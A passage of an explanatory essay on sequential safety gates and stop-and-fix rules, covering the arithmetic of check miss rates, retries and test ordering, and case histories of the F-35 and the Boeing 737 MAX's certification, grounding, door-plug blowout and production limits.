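# Sequential safety gates and stop-and-fix rules in aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and AI

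## Serial gates and parallel checks

A safety gate is a check that work must pass before its next stage may begin. Engineers put gates where a mistake becomes dangerous or very expensive to undo, such as before a builder pours concrete over reinforcing steel or before an airline puts passengers into a new type of aircraft. If the work fails, it stops while someone finds and fixes the fault, then goes through the check again. Companies that train frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) can place gates similarly. They might put one before a reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks, and another before the public gets access.

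The alternative is to run checks in parallel. Several teams test at the same time, other work may continue, and somebody combines the results at the end. Both arrangements can use the same tests and pass marks, and on the simplest assumptions they then catch the same number of faults. The advantage of running checks in series is that people have built, sold or switched on less by the time a check finds a fault.

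### One cycle, from failed check to release

Suppose a factory makes water pumps. Before packing, it pressurizes each pump to ten bar, and the pump must lose no more than 0.1 bar in half an hour. That requirement is an *acceptance criterion*, the stated result that counts as a pass. The factory must write it down before testing, because a team that chooses the figure afterwards can justify whatever loss it measured.

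One pump loses 0.4 bar. The tester stops it, tags it so that nobody packs it, and writes a *deficiency report*, a record of a fault or a departure from requirements. Other industries call this a condition report, a nonconformance report or a problem report. A useful report gives the pump's serial number, the criterion, the measured value and the name of the person who has to act. It stays open until someone with the authority to close it has seen evidence that the problem is gone.

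Now the factory looks for the cause. The pump leaked because its seal cracked, and a new seal would quickly get it through the test. But the seal cracked because the supplier changed the rubber in March, and every pump since then has a seal made from the new rubber. The changed rubber is the *root cause*, the underlying reason for a fault, which will produce the fault again if it isn't removed. *Corrective action* is work that removes a fault and its cause. Somebody records and checks this work before closing the report. Here it includes replacing the seal, giving the supplier a tighter specification and finding the other affected pumps.

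Searching for the cause also takes time. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives the order of tests that keeps the average search shortest when exactly one part is faulty. Each part's testing time is divided by the probability that it is the faulty one, and the parts are tested from the smallest ratio to the largest. Suppose the seal has a 50% chance of being faulty and takes five hours to test, a valve 30% and one hour, and the casing 20% and four hours. The ratios are 10, 3.3 and 20, so the mechanic should test the valve first, even though the seal is more likely to be faulty. That order takes 5.3 hours on average, against 6.3 for starting with the seal and then trying the valve. The rule assumes a single fault. A mechanic who stops at the first faulty part will miss a second one, which is a good reason to test the whole pump again afterwards.

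So the repaired pump goes back to the same test, with the same criterion. It may also need to repeat tests it had already passed. The mechanic opened the housing to reach the seal, so yesterday's electrical insulation result may no longer apply. After the pump passes these tests, someone releases it. In the nuclear industry, a *hold point* is a gate that a named person or body must formally release, so a lack of objection never counts as permission. For a complicated system, the releasing body may want a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

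Work can also get past a gate without passing it. A *conditional release* is permission to proceed with listed items still open, each with a later deadline: the pump may go to the warehouse today if the insulation test follows by Friday. A *waiver* is a decision to proceed although the work has not met a criterion: the customer takes the pump that loses 0.4 bar. If Friday comes and nobody looks, the conditional release has become a waiver that nobody decided on. (How organisations use waivers in practice is a matter for "What the cases share and where they differ".)

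### How many faults get through

Let p be the share of products that carry a fault when they reach the checks, and let d1, d2 and so on up to dn be the share of faults that each check catches. A faulty product gets out only if every check misses it. If the checks are independent, meaning that a fault which slipped past one check is no harder than any other for the next check to find, then the share of all products that leave with their original fault is

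p(1 − d1)(1 − d2)...(1 − dn).

Running checks in sequence does not, by itself, catch more faults than running them at the same time, provided that one failed check is enough to hold a product back. Multiplying the checks' miss rates gives the same result in both cases, and the order of the checks doesn't change it.

(This does hold each d fixed, and sometimes the order changes d itself. An inspector can judge reinforcing steel far better before the concrete goes on.)

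Suppose 20% of products have a fault, and three independent checks each catch 80% of faults. The share of products that leave with a fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%, which is 16 in 10,000. If all three checks miss the same faults, the second and third add nothing to the first, and 4% of products leave with a fault, which is 400 in 10,000. That is 25 times as many, but each check still catches 80% of faults, so the overlap can't be seen in any one check's record.

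Even a small overlap in what the checks miss can let through many more faults. Suppose one fault in ten is invisible to all three checks, perhaps because the same people wrote them from the same mistaken description of how customers use the product. If the checks are independent for the other faults, and each still catches 80% of faults overall, about 2% of products leave with a fault. That is more than twelve times the figure for fully independent checks. Adding more checks of the same kind would hardly help, because the invisible faults alone affect 2% of products. Only a check that tests something different can bring the rate below that.

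The weak point of any claim that a product is safe because it passed many tests is the assumption that the tests miss faults independently. Multiplying their miss rates gives the chance that a fault escapes every test only if that assumption holds, and individual pass rates can't show that it does. One way to check is to plant known faults and compare which ones each test misses. If the tests miss mostly the same faults, more faults will escape all of them than the multiplication predicts.

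### False stops and second attempts

Checks also stop sound products. If each of ten gates wrongly stops 5% of sound products, the chance that a sound product clears all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% are wrongly stopped at least once. To match that result with as many criteria as the American reactor in "Vogtle Unit 3 and its 398 criteria for loading fuel", each criterion would need a false-stop rate of about 0.13%.

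False alarms make up a larger share of stops at later gates. Suppose the three independent checks described earlier each have a 5% false-stop rate, and the factory properly repairs whatever they catch. At the first gate, 20% of arriving products are faulty, and four stops in five are right. By the third gate, earlier repairs have reduced the share of faulty products to 0.8%, and about one stop in nine is right. Staff at the last gate therefore correctly learn from experience that its alarms are usually wrong, and they learn this where the deadline is closest and everyone else most wants to hear it.

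One remedy is to pass a product if at least k out of n tests pass, the type of rule that *Distributionally Robust $k$-of-$n$ Sequential Testing* (2026) concerns. Requiring any two of three checks to pass, instead of all three, cuts false stops from about 14% of sound products to 0.7%, but it raises the share of all products that leave with a fault from 0.16% to about 2.1%. Requiring every check to pass therefore suits cases where a missed fault is much worse than a delay, while a k-of-n rule suits cases where the delay is much worse.

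The other remedy is to run the test again, which people do without thinking of it as a change to the rules. This is sometimes reasonable, because a test with some randomness can fail a sound product by chance, and one free retry cuts the false-stop rate from 5% to 0.25%. But a retry also gives a faulty product a second chance to pass. If it has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 36% chance of passing at least once in two. With one free retry at each of three gates, the share of products that leave with a fault rises from 0.16% to 0.93%.

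With more attempts the gate more or less dissolves. A faulty product that goes back unchanged for up to five attempts gets through unless it fails all five times, and the chance of that is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, about 33%. So it gets through 67% of the time. No one in this story has lied or lowered the criterion, and the final certificate records a real pass. (All this assumes that luck plays a fresh part in each attempt. A test that always gives the same result for the same product will fail it five times out of five.)

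The deficiency report guards against this. If the rules require an entry on what changed since the last failure, an unchanged product cannot simply be resubmitted. The record should also include every attempt, since a pass on the fifth try is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

### Which test goes first

Even if the order of tests doesn't affect which faults slip through, it can greatly affect the cost of testing. Operations researchers have studied this as the sequential testing problem. Each test has a cost and a known chance of failure, testing ends as soon as the result is clear, and the aim is to minimize the average total cost. When every test must pass, testing ends at the first failure, so the best order starts with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Mitten (1960), Boothroyd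 (1960) and Kadane (1969) established this rule independently.

Suppose test A takes 10 days and fails 10% of the time, while test B takes 4 days and fails 30% of the time. Dividing each test's duration by its failure rate gives 100 for A and about 13 for B, so B should go first. The team then always spends 4 days on B but runs A only in the 70% of cases where B passes, so the expected time is 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11 days. With A first, the expected time is 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6 days.

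To see why the rule works, let c be the number of days a test takes and q its chance of failure. Putting A first takes qB × cA − qA × cB more days on average than putting B first, which here is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 days. That difference is positive exactly when A has the higher ratio of c to q. In a longer list, swapping two neighbouring tests doesn't change the average time spent on the tests before and after them, so one can keep swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order until none are left.

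Running A and B in parallel takes 10 calendar days and 14 days of effort. Cancelling A as soon as B fails reduces both.

| Arrangement | Expected calendar days | Expected days of effort |
|---|---|---|
| B first, then A | 11 | 11 |
| A first, then B | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Side by side, both to the end | 10 | 14 |
| Side by side, A cancelled if B fails | 8.2 | 12.2 |

The parallel arrangement is faster, but a full parallel run finishes only one day sooner than the better of the two serial orders and requires three more days of work. It also has an advantage not shown in the table. If there are two faults, the team learns about both at once, whereas the serial version stops at the first and the team finds the second later.

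The rule leans on assumptions that real projects strain. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviewed two decades of work on the subject and notes that many studies take the test results to be independent of each other. Without independence the problem becomes NP-complete, even when a single failure decides the outcome, which means that nobody knows a method that finds the best order quickly for every large case. An approximate method exists whose expected cost is at most four times the best possible, a guarantee that will not excite many project managers. (Readers who go to this literature should know that it uses "parallel" for something else, a system that works if any one of its parts works. For such a system the best order divides cost by the chance of *passing*.)

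Another difficulty is that a team with a new kind of product has to guess the chances of failure. *Distributionally Robust $k$-of-$n$ Sequential Testing* replaces each exact probability with a range and looks for the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost across those ranges. A rough guess is often enough. In the example, B stays in front until its chance of failure drops below 4%, so an engineer who is unsure whether the true figure is 15% or 45% can still put B in front.

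Some tests have to follow a fixed order. A crew cannot test a reactor at full power before loading the fuel, for example. Researchers have extended the rule to some patterns of fixed precedence, and to tests run in batches with a set-up cost for each batch, which is closer to how a laboratory books its equipment. All of these models minimise the cost of reaching an answer, but they leave out harm and what the rest of the organisation does while it waits.

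### Carrying on while a fault is open

A true gate is valuable because the rest of the organisation waits for the result. Suppose a test takes 60 days and a factory builds three machines a day. If the test fails, the factory has to repair one machine if production waited, but about 180 if it continued, some of them already with customers.

Waiting for a test result also costs money, and a crude comparison can help a manager decide whether to wait. Let W be the cost of waiting, R the extra cost of rework if production has gone ahead and the test then fails, and q the chance that it fails. Going ahead is cheaper on average when q × R is less than W. If waiting costs $2 million and rework would cost $15 million, the break-even chance of failure is about 13%. A manager who considers only money should therefore go ahead when the chance is 10% (expected rework of $1.5 million) and wait when it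 is 30% ($4.5 million). In practice, the comparison tends to be unreliable because the people who estimate q are usually the people who designed the product, and because R has no sensible figure when the fault could kill someone.

Order also matters for repairs, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Suppose each of three gates independently misses 20% of faults. A product that fails the first gate, is repaired and starts again must still pass all three, which together miss only 0.8% of new faults. A product that fails the third gate and repeats only that gate faces a single check, which misses 20%. The second situation is more likely with parallel checks, because all the results arrive together and repeating the ones that passed seems wasteful. Repeating every check after every repair lowers the miss rate to 0.8% but causes more false stops. A sensible compromise is to repeat a passed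 check only if the repair changed something that the result depended on, and to record that judgment in the deficiency report.

The F-35, a fighter aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies, is the obvious example of production that went ahead before testing was finished. Defense One (2022) reported that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the programme for Congress, had warned that the more aircraft Lockheed built before operational testing ended, the higher the risk of expensive retrofits. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* report of May 2024, the Defense Department took delivery of over 900 aircraft, more than a third of its planned total, before it approved full-rate production. Meanwhile, tests and inspections found parts that cracked, corroded or came loose. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) counted 830 requests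 from Lockheed to deliver aircraft that did not fully meet the contract. In March 2025, 475 of the requests were still open, some after 15 years. That June the programme asked for over $283 million, in part to correct such defects.

The US services also refused delivery of new jets whose upgraded computers and software were not ready, and Lockheed kept building jets and parked them. In July 2024 the programme began accepting jets that could not fight, using them for training and withholding about $5 million on each. This was close to a conditional release, with withheld money in place of a deadline. The programme had accepted 174 of these jets by May 2025. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time in which US F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials blamed the latest drop partly on the new jets with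 unfinished software, and partly on scarce parts and corrosion.

Overlap can also rule out a return to the older part. According to Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars*, Lockheed has delivered six F-35Bs to the Marine Corps without radars because a new model is late. Defense Daily's *Air Force Leadership And AETC Consult On Uses For Future F-35As* explained that the Air Force is planning for F-35As without radars too, and that it cannot simply install the old radar because the bulkhead built for the new one does not accept it.

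The same programme has also made a proper stop. After an F-35B crashed in December 2022, the programme office halted deliveries of engines and aircraft while it looked for the root cause. It found that a vibrating fuel tube had contributed, and approved a redesigned tube as the final fix. According to GAO, engine deliveries resumed in mid-February 2023 and aircraft deliveries in March, after the office had identified the cause. Pratt & Whitney, the engine maker, kept building engines throughout, so even in this case the gate applied to delivery and not to production.

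GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) nevertheless criticises "slow, linear development approaches" and puts the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability at over 12 years. GAO also found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, which then delayed them. Its recommendation amounts to one strict gate at the start, to check whether the technology is ready, followed by quick rounds of design and testing.

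## The Boeing 737 MAX from design approval to production

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in 2017, the newest version of a design from the 1960s. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. In January 2024, about three years after the model returned to service, a panel blew out of the side of another 737 MAX in flight.

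In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls the safety gates discussed in this section. It approves a design by issuing a type certificate and decides when a grounded model may fly again. It also oversees production, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

### Four reviews of the software

An inspector can't judge an aircraft's software by looking at the finished product, so regulators look at how the developer made it. The usual standard is DO-178, from the American industry body RTCA. Version B dates from 1992 and version C from 2011. The FAA accepts version C as one way, though not the only way, of meeting its rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). The standard sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm. Version C has 71 for level A software, whose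 failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for level D, whose failure would be minor.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49, 2003) explained how the agency's engineers should check a developer's work against the software standard DO-178B, and set out four reviews for doing so.

| Review | When it takes place | Main data the developer provides | Signs that the work is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
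| Planning | Most plans and standards are complete | Plans for certification, development, testing, version control and quality assurance | The developer has approved the plans and resolved their deficiencies |
| Development | At least half of the requirements, design and code is complete and reviewed | Requirements, design description, source code, problem reports | Code traces back to detailed requirements, and those trace back to the requirements for the whole system |
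| Verification | At least half of the test data is complete and reviewed | Test cases, procedures and results, a record of the test environment, problem reports | The developer has run the tests and documented the results |
| Final | The final version is built and fully verified | An index of exactly what the software contains, problem reports, quality records, an accomplishment summary | All data are complete and approved, and the developer has resolved deficiencies from the last conformity review |

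The accomplishment summary is the developer's final account of how the software met the standard. Reviewers mostly check a sample of the system requirements, following each one through the design and code to its test results. If the developer can't show that it met an objective, the reviewer records a *finding*. The FAA may do the review itself or delegate it to designated engineering representatives, private engineers it authorises, who often work for the manufacturer.

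Only the final review is strictly a gate. The development and verification reviews can begin with half the data missing, and the developer keeps working in the meantime. Reviewers who find a bad practice at the halfway point can therefore have it corrected before it affects the other half. The FAA also warned that defining four reviews did not mean every project needed exactly four. Some projects could combine reviews and others might need more.

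### Problem reports that stay open

DO-178C allows a developer to finish a project with unresolved faults if the accomplishment summary lists the open "problem reports", the industry's name for deficiency reports. Patmos, an engineering consultancy with some interest in the problem looking bad, complains in *How AMC/AC 20-189 Stops “Un-Accomplishment Summaries”* that many applicants abused this permission by submitting long lists of unresolved faults that nobody had sorted. But the FAA itself considered existing guidance inconsistent and incomplete, and it set out a common scheme in *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022).

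The scheme separates *resolved* from *closed*. A problem is resolved when the developer has corrected or fully mitigated it and verified the result, and closed only after a formal review confirms this. The applicant puts every report that is still open into one of four classes:

- *Significant*: the problem could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or break the operating rules.
- *Functional*: it affects, or could affect, something the system does.
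- *Process*: the developer departed from its procedures in a way that cannot affect safety or function.
- *Life cycle data*: a document or other record is deficient, though the process was sound.

If a problem fits several classes, the highest one applies. The applicant should fix a significant problem before approval unless the applicant can show that its effect on safety is acceptable. Other problems may stay open. A summary lists each open report with the affected part, the conditions in which the problem occurs, its class and its links to other open reports. For significant and functional problems, the summary also lists any mitigations and any limits on use of the equipment. The applicant has to justify any claim that a problem cannot affect safety or function.

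This is a conditional release without a deadline, because the FAA sets no date for fixing open faults. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on how a fault is classified, and mitigations count towards the classification. A supplier who expects the aircraft maker or the pilot to deal with a fault has a reason to rank it lower. As a partial safeguard, a mitigation that another party controls counts only if that party has confirmed it. A supplier who can't tell whether a fault will be functional or significant once installed should also classify it as significant.

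### What the FAA removed in 2017 and 2018

In its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), the FAA deleted the order's detailed descriptions of the four reviews to allow flexibility in conducting reviews. It also deleted the chapter on how closely FAA staff should be involved in a project, to align the order with its newer risk-based policy, but kept the worksheets for that decision in an appendix.

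The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) dropped twelve more chapters, including those on supplier oversight and problem reporting. The agency said it did this to eliminate duplication or conflict, because other guidance now covered the topics or it had removed them. The number of reviews, "if any", now depends on factors such as the software's level, its novelty and the applicant's experience. The guidelines kept the conformity inspection, in which an inspector confirms that the software in a test aircraft is the approved version.

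The crashes can't be blamed on these two revisions, because the FAA certified the first model, the MAX 8, on 8 March 2017, a month before the first revision took effect.

### How MCAS passed

The MAX's engines are larger and sit further forward than those on earlier 737s. When the nose is high, the engine casings produce lift that tends to push it higher. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brings the nose down without a command from the pilot by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Its main input is the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A vane on each side of the nose measures this angle.

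MCAS was originally designed to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed. It removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. After this change, a false reading from a single angle-of-attack vane could trigger MCAS, and it could act again five seconds after the pilot had trimmed against it. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee set this out in its October 2019 final report on the first crash, Lion Air flight 610.

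Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure. Under FAA guidance, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly 14.4 million hours a year in total. It could have 144 major failures of one kind every year and still meet the guidance, but only one catastrophic failure in about 70 years. A catastrophic failure also must not result from any single fault, so a design with one sensor would not have been allowed if Boeing had classed the activation as catastrophic.

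The label rested on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault behind it. The test pilots therefore never experienced the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that came with the fault. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

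The first safety assessment had a weak premise even before Boeing expanded MCAS, and many of the people who might have questioned the expansion did not know about it. According to a 2020 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA that detailed the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. In January 2021 Boeing admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. As a result, the manuals left MCAS out, and most pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air crash.

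The software on flight 610 followed its requirements. The left vane read about 21 degrees too high. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, the requirements called for nose-down movement at such a reading, and the software commanded it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. A reviewer who traced that requirement through the code to its test would have found no error. Three more software reviews would also have missed the fault, because they would all have relied on the same mistaken description, the overlap described under "How many faults get through". Only the safety assessment could have caught it, because no other check required anyone to ask what a wrong reading would do to a pilot.

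The rules for modified software have a similar limit. When a developer modifies approved software, the FAA expects a change impact analysis, which determines how far the change reaches and what the developer must verify again. With MCAS the important effect lay outside the software, in the beliefs about pilots that had justified a single sensor. (Whether changes to an AI model void its earlier tests is a question for "What carries over to AI deployment".)

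The MAX also had the opposite kind of fault, in which the software did not meet its requirements. Every aircraft should have warned its pilots when the two vanes disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that its engineers had found the fault in 2017, had decided that it did not affect safety and had left the repair for a later software update. Under the 2022 scheme, a manufacturer that judged the fault the same way would probably have classified it as "functional", and the aircraft could still have flown.

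### The grounding

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on new software. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The agency judged that the new instructions made the risk acceptable until the software was ready.

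The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft encountered the same fault and landed safely by switching off the electric trim. Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention the continuous stall warning or that they had switched off the trim. According to the Indonesian investigators, the mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked key information.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, again after a false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA's directive and review summary of November 2020 set out what had to change before the aircraft could carry passengers again.

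| Problem | Required change |
|---|---|
| One faulty vane could set off MCAS | The software compares both vanes and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could act again and again | It acts once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
| Its movements could add up to more than a pilot could hold | Pilots can always overcome it with the control column |
| The disagreement warning was missing on most aircraft | New display software provides it on all of them |
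| A computer fault could move the stabiliser | The two flight control computers check each other's commands |
| A short circuit in the trim wiring could do the same | Airlines separate the wires |
| Pilots might not recognise the failure | Revised checklists, and simulator training before a pilot flies the MAX again |
| A vane could be out of calibration, or an aircraft could suffer in storage | A test of the vanes and a flight without passengers for each aircraft |

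The list of required fixes grew during the grounding. Boeing said it had finished the new MCAS software in mid-May 2019, two months into the grounding. In June, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault inside a flight control computer could also drive the stabiliser, and that a pilot might not recover quickly enough. Boeing redesigned the system so that the two computers monitor each other. A later review found the wiring problem. Neither fault had played a part in the crashes. If the FAA had checked only the MCAS repair, the aircraft could have returned to service in the summer of 2019 with both faults.

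FAA pilots flew the certification tests of the new design from 29 June to 1 July 2020. A technical advisory board with members from NASA and the Air Force also reviewed the design, and authorities from Canada, Brazil and Europe joined the FAA in testing the training. The FAA published its proposed directive for public comment and lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. European and Canadian regulators followed in January 2021. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*, China did not let the MAX resume flying until 2023.

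This stop-and-fix process was thorough, but the criteria for restarting were developed during the stop, which left room for argument about when it should end. In December 2019 the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told Boeing that its return schedule was unrealistic and that its public statements looked like an attempt to hurry the agency. Boeing also kept building the aircraft until January 2020, when about 400 undelivered jets were in storage, all of which then needed the changes.

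European regulators let the MAX return to service with two vanes, but Boeing agreed to develop a further safeguard against false readings. In December 2022 Congress required airlines to add the improvement to existing aircraft within three years of the certification of the largest model, the MAX 10. The FAA certified that model on 20 October 2026 with the improved system installed, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026). The retrofits are therefore due by October 2029. The FAA had certified the smallest model, the MAX 7, on 3 August, according to Reuters' *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* (2026).

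### A removal that nobody recorded

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing through about 14,800 feet out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug tore away. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit opening when the plane has too few seats to need that exit. This one measured about 74 by 150 centimetres. The crew landed 14 minutes later with all 177 people aboard, eight of whom had minor injuries.

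NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the loss of the door plug to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards off its fittings were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights, too little for a pilot to notice on a walk around the aircraft, until it came free. Investigators said at a hearing covered by Good Morning America that one correctly fitted bolt could have prevented this.

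The bolts were missing because workers had removed them to open the plug, which was the only way to reach rivets that had to be redone on the frame just in front of it. Inspectors had already accepted the plug's installation, so Boeing's rules required a removal record listing the removed parts, the steps for putting them back and the quality inspections needed afterwards. Nobody wrote one. Other workers later closed the plug without its bolts, and no inspector looked at it because the factory's records did not show that it needed inspection.

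A second safeguard also failed. Work that could not be finished at its proper place on the line "travelled" with the aircraft to a later position. Boeing had a procedure for documenting this deferred work, called the short stamp process, but workers did not apply it correctly here. The NTSB concluded that correct use might have given somebody a chance to notice the missing bolts, although it would not have replaced the removal record.

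Some arithmetic shows why the record matters more than the inspector. Suppose an inspector notices missing bolts 95% of the time, but workers write a record for only 80% of removals. Of every hundred such faults the inspection catches 76, and 20 of the 24 that escape never reach an inspector at all. An inspector who noticed 99% would raise the total only to 79. A gate that opens a new inspection when somebody files a report is therefore only as good as the filing. (Unrecorded fixes also troubled the reactor site in "Vogtle Unit 3 and its 398 criteria for loading fuel".)

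The NTSB found that compliance problems with Boeing's parts-removal instruction went back at least ten years and persisted after Boeing took corrective action that the FAA accepted. The instruction was hard to use, and on-the-job training did little to prepare people for rare tasks such as opening a door plug. Nobody with experience of that task was on duty when workers opened and closed this one. Investigators never found out who had left the bolts out. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, with the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. It recommended a simpler instruction, recurrent training, a better search for root causes, and a redesign of the plug's securing system for new and existing aircraft.

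Boeing has since changed how it decides whether an aircraft may move down the line. Its head of quality, Hector Silva, told a newspaper that whichever team was working on the aircraft used to decide, and that the teams were inconsistent (report carried by Head Topics as *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027, Cuts 5% of Commercial*). Now engineering, operations and quality staff use the same "move ready" criteria. Silva credits the change with helping to halve travelled, or deferred, work. The figure is Boeing's own, but it is relevant because the bolts went missing during deferred work.

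### The cap on monthly output

The day after the blowout, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same type of door plug. It released them from 24 January as airlines completed inspections. It also limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. This was looser than a production stop because Boeing could keep building and delivering aircraft while it fixed its procedures, but it could not recover its losses by building above that rate.

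To build the 737 MAX faster, Boeing has to show the FAA that its production is under control. Its safety and quality plan of May 2024 names six measures for judging this, including hours of rework, shortages of parts and the number of jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. FAA inspectors then review the production lines. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports that the agency agreed in October 2025 to raise the limit to 42 aircraft a month. The FAA said in a statement, printed in Hürriyet Daily News' *FAA permits Boeing to boost production on 737 MAX*, that its inspectors had conducted extensive reviews and that its direct oversight had not changed. The statement did not mention a required score, so outsiders cannot see what counted as a pass.

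The next step was 47 aircraft a month. Boeing tried out its system at that rate and then completed a final "capstone" review with the FAA in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. The chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, was "highly confident" and expected the factories to settle at 47 within months. But by September slow wing production was holding them back, Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported. In late October Ortberg moved the target for a stable 47 into 2027 and planned for 52 in the second half of that year, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). Actual output in late 2026 is about 42 a month.

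The FAA's limit is therefore no longer what holds Boeing back. This may mean the review in May came too early, since a factory that reaches a rate in a trial may not be able to keep it up. But how Boeing responds when it falls behind matters more, and so far it has moved the date. Ortberg also said that Renton could not build 57 a month with the current safety and quality processes, which is one reason for a fourth line in nearby Everett. He explained that if one line has a problem, the others can help offset it. With this spare capacity, a pause disrupts production less, so it is easier for a manager to stop a line.

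### Did the FAA delegate too much?

Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of Boeing's own staff performs certification work for the FAA. Boeing therefore pays many of the people who decide whether it has met the rules, an arrangement the House committee called "conflicted representation." The committee described cases in which these employees had failed to pass on safety concerns to the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on them.

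The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, defended delegation on practical grounds, telling the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Boeing replied that the FAA had considered the final configuration of MCAS and concluded that it met every requirement. That reply is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's finding about the certification engineers, and even harder to reconcile with Boeing's own admission in 2021. An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary also supported the FAA, concluding in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective, though it recommended improvements.

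The door plug case weakens the objection. The FAA (2026) explains that it took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and began to return it only in September 2025. Boeing built the Alaska Airlines jet in 2023, so the FAA must have issued its airworthiness certificate, yet the bolts were missing. The agency had also accepted ten years of corrective action that did not work. The NTSB found that the FAA's record systems could not identify repeated problems, and recommended that the agency keep audit records for longer than five years. CBS News reported that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at the hearing that the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA.

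The evidence suggests that who signs an approval matters less than whether that person knows what has changed, and neither the FAA's engineers in 2016 nor its inspectors in 2023 knew. Delegation makes this problem worse in design approval, because the FAA depends heavily on what the manufacturer chooses to explain. Congress tried to address this weakness in its 2020 certification reform, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems and gives the FAA a say over which of their employees may act on the agency's behalf. According to CAPA, the MAX 10 is the first airliner certified to the full extent of that law.

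From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable quality findings whichever of them issued the certificates. In July 2026 it returned the task to Boeing in full, saying that FAA inspectors could now spend more time on problems earlier in production. This is decent evidence that Boeing's staff are no more lenient than the government's at the final check. But the FAA's announcement doesn't include the number of findings, and the comparison can't reveal faults that both sides miss, such as four missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

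## Vogtle Unit 3 and its 398 criteria for loading fuel

Vogtle is a nuclear power station near Waynesboro, Georgia. Its Unit 3 was the first reactor of Westinghouse's standard AP1000 design to start up in the United States. Georgia Power owns the largest share, and its sister company Southern Nuclear holds the licence to operate it. The reactor entered commercial service on 31 July 2023, about seven years late.

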